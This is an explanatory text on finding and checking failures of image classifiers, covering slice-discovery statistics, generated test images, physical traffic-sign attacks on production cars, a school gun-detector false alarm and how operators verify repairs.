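Anyone who examines enough slices will find some with high error rates. Suppose a classifier has a true error rate of 5% everywhere, and a tester draws 1,000 random slices of 50 images each. A slice contains 2.5 errors on average. The chance that it contains eight or more, an observed rate of at least 16%, is about 0.3%. About three of the 1,000 slices will therefore seem to have more than three times the normal error rate, and the tester can probably find something that the images in each one have in common.

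Testing on new images catches most of these false discoveries. The tester could collect 50 new images for each description and accept the description only if the classifier gets at least six wrong. A slice with a true error rate of 5% passes this test about 4% of the time, while one with a true rate of 16% passes about 83% of the time. If a tester checks a hundred descriptions and none describes a real failure, about four will still pass, so the tester may want a stricter limit. Zhang and colleagues report that one version of their method worked about as well with a standard correction for the number of descriptions tested as without it.

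The weak cluster of 14 dogs is a good candidate for such a check. Its 71% accuracy means four errors, where one or two would be normal. If the true error rate were 10% in every cluster, a group of 14 would contain four or more errors about 4% of the time. With nine clusters and the same chance for each, at least one would have a result this unlikely about a third of the time. Four errors are therefore weak evidence that blur confuses the classifier, though it may well do so.

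*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) proposes two scores for slice discovery methods. The discovery rate is the share of the true failing slices that a method finds, and the false discovery rate is the share of its proposed slices that don't match any true failing slice. Calculating either score requires a list of the true failing slices, which normally exists only for artificial data.

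### Generating images to test a description

Fresh images of a rare slice are hard to find, and a generator can produce them on demand. Wiles and colleagues combined Imagen, which makes pictures from text, with Flamingo, which writes captions for pictures. They used them to test a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

1. *Generate.* Make many images from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)".
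2. *Classify.* Run the classifier on them, and record how often it errs.
3. *Caption.* Group similar errors and describe them in words, for example "it is on a flower".
4. *Regenerate.* Make new images from the prompt with this description added.
5. *Compare.* Check whether the classifier errs more often on the new images than on the plain ones.

The new images in the fourth step serve as fresh data, so a description based on a few chance errors will usually fail the comparison. Wiles and colleagues also shorten the successful descriptions to find out which words matter. They did not count near misses as errors, such as calling a crayfish a lobster. For three classes, they measured how often the classifier gave one particular wrong label:

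| Image | Wrong label | Plain prompt | With the description | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat, green background | Snow leopard | 0.00022% | 0.0032% | 14 |
| Fly on a flower | Bee | 0.0014% | 0.72% | 497 |
| Crayfish in a net | Chainlink fence | 0.00047% | 1.73% | 3,721 |

The ratios are so large partly because these particular errors were extremely rare on plain images. The error rate for all wrong labels rose only from 0.48% to 4.11% for flies on flowers and from 0.93% to 6.31% for crayfish in nets. Wiles and colleagues generated images until they had 20 errors of each kind, which took about 4.3 million plain images of crayfish but only 1,200 of crayfish in nets. A count of 20 has a standard error of about 22%, so each ratio is uncertain by about a third, which is precise enough to rule out chance as the explanation.

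### Checks on real photographs

Two other generators gave similar results, though with only 30 images per prompt. This is some evidence that the classifier wasn't just reacting to something odd about Imagen's pictures. With DALL·E 2, for instance, it mistook nine of the flies on flowers for bees, but none of the plain flies.

Wiles and colleagues also tested the classifier on real photographs, taking 30 from Google Image Search for each query. It mistook a fly for a bee in none of the "fly" photographs and two of the "fly on flower" photographs. It mistook a crayfish for a chainlink fence in none of the "crayfish" photographs and four of the "crayfish in net" photographs. These counts are weak evidence that flowers and nets contribute to the errors. If flowers made no difference, both bee errors would still fall among the flower photographs about one time in four. If nets made no difference,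 all four crayfish errors would fall among the net photographs about one time in 18.

In a larger check of 36 further failures, Wiles and colleagues downloaded the first 100 search results for each query and ran five versions of ResNet-50 on them. Only six of the failures appeared in these images. For example, the networks labelled 10.3% of flying robins as hummingbirds, compared with 1.1% of robins in general. For the other 30, the wrong label never appeared, with or without the description.

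Wiles and colleagues suggest that there were too few photographs to reveal the failures. That is a good explanation for failures that affect well under 1% of images, but some failures were far more common in the generated images. The classifier labeled 42% of generated white, fluffy feather boas as Maltese dogs. If the rate on real photographs were even 5%, a network would have less than a 1% chance of making no such error in 100 photographs. Either the failure depended on how Imagen renders feather boas, or the search results didn't fit the description.

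### Generated test sets

The same tools can build collections of errors. Wiles and colleagues captioned the photographs in ImageNet-A, generated up to a thousand images from each caption, and kept those that a chosen model misclassified. This gave 12,332 images for a ResNet-50 and 9,536 for a vision transformer.

The errors transferred to other models. Another ResNet-50, trained from a different starting point, failed on 78% of the first set, and another transformer failed on 77% of the second. Three models that had also trained on a larger version of ImageNet still failed on 39% to 53% of the first set and 50% to 61% of the second.

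Some of this transfer may come from bad images. Even for unambiguous prompts, Imagen drew the wrong object about 1.45% of the time. Keeping only the misclassified images raises the share of such mistakes, as it did for ImageNet-A, and other accurate models would appear to fail on them too. Someone would have to look through the images to remove the bad ones.

### The generator's idea of a crayfish

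Error rates on generated images are a poor guide to error rates in use. The same ResNet-50 misclassified 16% of Persian cats, 8% of flies and 18% of crayfish in real photographs from ImageNet's test set, but less than 1% of each in images generated from plain prompts. Wiles and colleagues suspect that Imagen generates unusually typical examples.

But Imagen can greatly overrepresent rare cases. Wiles and colleagues looked through 100 of its crayfish images and found that 9% contained a blue one, while estimates for nature are about 1 in 10,000. Suppose a classifier misreads 20% of blue crayfish and 1% of others. Its error rate would be 2.7% on the generated images but only 1.002% on crayfish in nature. A tester who relied on the generated images would put a lot of effort into a failure that almost never happens in nature.

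Generators also have systematic failures. In *Failure Atlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for prompts that an older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, could not follow reliably. They combined things with attributes, generated 25 images for each combination, and had another model check the images. They counted a combination as a failure if its success rate was below 80%, and found over 247,000 failures. They linked many of these to a shortage of similar images in the generator's training data. This is a problem for anyone testing a classifier, because rare combinations are often the ones testers most want to generate. Newer generators presumably follow prompts better, but a tester should still look at a sample of the images before blaming the classifier.

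### Descriptions that nobody tries

All these methods can find systematic failures, but none can prove that a classifier has no others. A method that searches existing data can't find a slice that the data lack, such as road signs at night in the German benchmark. A generator can draw a sign at night, but only if a person or a program prompts it to. Wiles and colleagues note that a plain prompt for a lawnmower might almost never produce one falling from the sky, although ImageNet contains such a picture.

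Searches also miss failures close to the ones they find. The automatic search had given a green background as the reason the classifier called Persian cats snow leopards. When Wiles and colleagues put the cats in snow instead, the classifier made this mistake five times as often, and its overall error rate rose from 0.64% to 8.15%. Some failures are hard to put into words. A person could easily see why the classifier called one picture a chainlink fence, but the caption gave too little detail to reproduce the cause.

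Testing every description is impractical. Chen and colleagues used a vocabulary of 758 things and 437 attributes, which allows about 7.36 million combinations even with at most two attributes at a time, and few of those would specify the angle of the sun or the dirt on a lens. A random sample of deployment inputs limits only the total error from slices that nobody has described. If a slice makes up 1 in 10,000 inputs and the classifier gets every input in it wrong, the overall error rate rises by at most 0.01 percentage points.

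## What failure searches show about classifiers in use

A classifier is only one part of a product, so its errors don't always become errors in the product. Some of the other parts stop errors from doing harm, and some cause failures of their own.

### From a laboratory model to a product

Most of the attacks described so far used the classifier's own gradients. A company that sells a sign reader keeps the model's parameters secret, so an outsider has to build an attack on a substitute model and hope it transfers to the real one. The product may also crop or compress each picture before classifying it, compare the camera with radar or a map, combine the answers from many video frames, or send doubtful cases to a person. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) argues that attacks are harder in practice because the attacker has to beat this whole pipeline.

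Extra parts can also add errors, as JPEG compression did for Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network.

Every benchmark image has a label, but nobody records the right answer for most inputs a deployed classifier receives. Suppose a weapon detector processes a million camera views, ten of which show a gun, and it raises 1,000 alerts, eight of them correct. Staff who check every alert will find 992 false alarms, but they won't learn about the two guns the detector missed. If they checked the remaining views at random, they would have to look at about 500,000 to expect to find one of those guns. They could walk past the cameras with replica guns, but that would measure the miss rate only for the poses, distances and lighting they thought to try.

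### Altered signs and production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs could consistently fool a commercial car's sign reader. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published attacks on four recent car models from popular US brands, without identifying the individual models.

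The researchers chose three attack methods that had already transferred between models in physical tests. Each method produces a pattern that should stop a detector from finding a sign. Since the cars' software was secret, they optimised the patterns against two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. One car could recognise only stop signs, two could recognise only speed limits, and one could recognise both. That gave five pairings of car and sign type, or 30 combinations with the three methods and two public detectors. For each combination, they drove past the sign three times at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a parking structure. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

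The cars displayed the unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed on all three runs and two succeeded on all three. Both successes made the same car miss a stop sign. In the original papers, the three methods transferred to other models 51.6% of the time on average.

An attack that works half the time would still fail all three runs in one case out of eight, so some of the 28 failed attacks may work occasionally. But since all 84 runs failed, it is unlikely that many of these attacks work often. Wang and colleagues also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign readers sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all the cars sold by five brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four of them.

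They attribute the low success rate to many cars storing the signs they detect. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. Lu and colleagues had suggested that a car could take a majority vote over successive frames, but a car that stores signs needs only one correct detection.

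Suppose there are m moments during the approach at which the car could detect and store the sign, and the attack works at moment i with probability fᵢ. If these chances are independent, the probability of hiding a real sign is

f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ,

while the probability of making the car display a sign that isn't there is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ).

With five moments and a 50% chance at each, the attacker hides a sign 3% of the time but makes a false one appear 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues applied these formulas to detection rates they had measured outdoors on public detectors. One method, used without access to the target's parameters, had an estimated success rate of 12.4% for hiding a stop sign and 64.2% for making one appear. They didn't try false signs on the production cars, so this remains a prediction. It also depends on the moments being independent. If lighting conditions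 make a pattern work either throughout an approach or not at all, hiding a sign is easier than the formula implies, and making one appear is harder.

Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed. The car without a memory for signs withstood all six attacks on it, and the car that missed the stop signs had one. The low speed may also have made the attacks look weaker than they are. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles per hour and about 4 seconds at 30. If an attack has a 90% chance of working in each second, it will hide the sign for the whole approach about 10% of the time at the lower speed and about 66% of the time at the higher one.

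Only an attack on the car itself could have revealed which car model would miss the stop sign. Results on public detectors predicted far more successful attacks than occurred and did not show which car was vulnerable. A slice search through ordinary photographs of road signs might find failures on signs with graffiti or stickers, but not on signs with a printed pattern that nobody has yet put on a road. Monitoring would also have helped little, because a missed sign normally leaves no record. Wang and colleagues reported their results to the manufacturers.

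### A false alarm at a school in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, four students were eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Maryland after football practice. The county's schools use Omnilert, a program that searches security camera images for guns, and it raised an alert. According to the students' lawsuit, as described in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), eight police officers arrived, several with guns drawn. They handcuffed and searched the students and found no weapon.

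People had corrected the program's mistake long before then. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | School safety officials and a police representative check it and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
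| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

Fifteen people received the alert. The principal didn't notice the cancellation. According to The Banner, a local news outlet, Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that someone who enlarged the picture on a phone could easily overlook the cancellation message.

Accounts of the original error differ. The inspector general attributed it to the position and angle of the student's hand, which held something near the hip that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers. The company blamed the lighting and other problems with the image. Taki Allen, the student holding the bag, saw the picture and said it looked like a bag of chips. The Banner reports that the company declined to release the picture, so outsiders can't judge whether the error was excusable.

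For the program overall, *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the company's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached schools between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. If both figures cover the same alerts, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects reached the schools, and fewer than four led to a police call.

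Matthews points out that some alerts involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look, so these figures don't mean that the program was wrong more than 99% of the time. Even a good detector would raise mostly false alarms, since so few of the objects that students carry are guns. But the figures cast doubt on the program's confidence scores. The lawsuit says that the program gave the Kenwood picture a 90% probability of showing a firearm. If it scored other forwarded alerts about as highly, those scores greatly overstated the chance of a firearm.

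Ordinary monitoring had therefore already shown that false alarms were common, and every cancelled alert came with a picture and a human judgement. These records are well suited to a slice search. A tester could look for groups such as shiny objects held near the hip, then film people carrying phones and snack bags that way to check whether the error rate is higher. A gradient search could probably design a bag that sets off the alarm, but the schools wouldn't learn from it how often ordinary bags do.

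The same approach applies to the complaint of racial bias. The inspector general found no bias, and The Banner explains that the software looks for objects, not race. Neither rules out bias, because a program that never receives a person's race can still make more errors on one group, for instance if some objects stand out less against dark skin. A direct test would compare false alarm rates for people with different skin colours who carry the same objects in the same way.

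None of these searches would have found the missed cancellation, because it happened after the classifier had produced its output. A drill in which someone sent a false alert through the whole system and watched what the staff did might have found it.

Missed guns are a separate problem. A student wounded in a shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its software was running but failed to detect the gun before the shooting started. No court has established this. Staff can't find such a miss by reviewing alert records, because a missed gun produces no alert.

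### What real attackers do

The slogan "real attackers don't compute gradients" comes from the title of a 2022 position paper by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues from universities and industry. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they couldn't identify anyone who had computed gradients to attack a real system. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real attacks, mostly from the public catalogue MITRE ATLAS. Academics had carried out some of these attacks without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to carry them out.

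*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about detecting computer network intrusions, repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradient attacks. It describes blind changes as more practical because they require no knowledge of the model and no test queries. However, it relies on the earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent evidence.

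The masks, wigs and cropped pictures in NIST's reports of actual fraud fit the claim. Gilmer and colleagues give further examples, such as virus writers who encrypt the harmful part of a program and randomise the code that decrypts it. They also discuss a proposed attack in which a driver alters a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it. They expect the alteration would only lead a person to review the photograph, and that a driver would prefer a clear spray meant to overexpose the plate, which, if it worked, would also defeat human reviewers.

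The absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because a successful attack with small changes would look like an ordinary error, and few victims would investigate it. An attacker can also search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that someone could make random changes to a file, keep the one that works best, and repeat from there. Lowd and Meek simulated a spammer doing something similar in 2005.

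The number of tries a product allows may therefore matter more than whether the attacker can compute a gradient. A thief can keep trying to unlock a stolen phone until it blocks further attempts, while someone testing a printed road sign has to drive past it again for each test. Gilmer and colleagues note that a social media company could ban a user after the first forbidden upload. It makes sense for most operators to test simple tricks and repeated attempts first, and to use a gradient attack to check how bad the failures could get.

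### Weighing attacks against ordinary use

A defence often makes a classifier worse on ordinary inputs, so an operator needs some way to decide whether it is worth having. Let p be the share of inputs that come from attackers. A model with an ordinary error rate c and an error rate v under attack has a total error rate of

(1 − p) · c + p · v.

Suppose that a more robust model has Δc more ordinary error and Δv less error under attack. It has the lower total error rate when p · Δv is greater than (1 − p) · Δc, which means when

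p > Δc / (Δc + Δv).

For example, an ordinary model might err on 5% of ordinary inputs and 90% of attacks, and a robust one on 7% and 52%. Then Δc is 2 points, Δv is 38 points, and the threshold is 2/40, or 5%:

| Share of attacks | Total error, ordinary model | Total error, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.85% | 7.45% |
| 5% | 9.25% | 9.25% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 11.5% |

Spam made up about 17% of the messages in the test by Dalvi and colleagues, so the share of altered messages could easily exceed the 5% threshold if most spammers used the attack. Altered road signs presumably make up far less than 5% of all road signs.

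But some errors cost more than others. If an error under attack does k times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold becomes

Δc / (Δc + k · Δv).

With k = 10, the threshold falls from 5% to about 0.5%. In a spam filter, k may be below 1, because losing an important message is worse than letting an advertisement through. With k = 0.1, the threshold rises to about 34%.

The formula treats p as fixed, but attackers adapt to what they find. If they can try again after a failure, they need an average of only 1.9 tries instead of 1.1 in the example, assuming the tries are independent, so the robust model prevents far fewer successful attacks than a 38-point improvement suggests. Attackers can also switch to unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and the robust model has more of those.

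Gilmer and colleagues reported a threshold of this kind in July 2018. They reproduced a graph comparing an undefended classifier with one trained by Adversarial Logit Pairing. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* explains that this defence trains on pairs of ordinary and altered images and encourages the classifier to give both images similar scores. According to the graph, the defence was worth using if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time and used the kind of attack tested, which took ten gradient steps.

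That number is now only of historical interest. In the same month, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) showed that a targeted attack could reduce the defended network's accuracy to 0.6%. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) found that the method may give some protection, especially combined with adversarial training, but much less than originally claimed. Two faster variants only made existing errors harder for gradient attacks to find.

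The threshold is only as reliable as the attack used to measure Δv. In the example above, if a stronger attack reduced the robust model's advantage from 38 points to 3, the threshold would rise from 5% to 40%. Goodfellow's advice in the same paper by Gilmer and colleagues is still sound. Operators should try to estimate the actual conditions, because assuming that attackers are never present is usually too optimistic and assuming that they always are is usually too pessimistic.

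### After someone finds a failure

The usual fix is to collect more examples of the kind the classifier gets wrong and retrain it. This worked when Zhang and colleagues' detector missed bicycles behind pedestrians, and it suits failures that are easy to describe and have plenty of real examples.

When retraining takes too long or doesn't help, the operator can restrict where the classifier runs. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that Hempfield Area High School had agreed to help train a weapons detector called Wi-AI, but switched it off because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns. The Kenwood students want a court to stop their district and the police from using Omnilert until better checks and training are in place.

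The operator can also add or improve human review. In Baltimore County, the inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and holding training twice a year. The district accepted these recommendations and had already retrained its administrators in November 2025. These changes address the missed cancellation but do not change the classifier. That same November, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School, in the same county, and they again found no weapon (Hoodline, 2025). Reviewers may also become less careful if nearly every alert they see is false.

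The operator has to check any repair on new cases. In late 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, updated its software and recalled 3,067 cars (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). The cars could slow or stop for a stopped school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then drive past it. In November 2026, the US road safety regulator began to investigate whether the repair was adequate. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after the update.

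The update may still have reduced the problem, because the cars may have met many more school buses after it than before. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the public can't see the total count. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. A useful comparison would use the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, before and after the update.

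The regulator hasn't yet determined the cause of the later incidents. The cars often slowed or stopped at first, so the classifier may have recognised the bus correctly, and the error may have been in the decision to continue. This failure was exposed by ordinary observation, when a video from Atlanta prompted the first investigation. Searching simulated encounters with school buses might have found it earlier, but altering pixels would be a poor way to test what a car does after it has stopped.

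The number of new examples an operator needs to check a repair depends on how common the failure was. By the same rule as in random testing, if the classifier used to misread 20% of a slice, 15 new examples without an error are decent evidence of an improvement, but if it used to misread 1%, the operator needs about 300. None of these examples should come from the retraining data, and the operator should also repeat the ordinary test in case the repair has caused errors elsewhere.

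An adversarial failure needs a different test. If the maker of the car that missed the stop signs adds photographs of those two patterns to its training data, the car might read both signs correctly and still miss the next pattern someone designs. The maker should therefore ask a tester to design new patterns against the repaired car.
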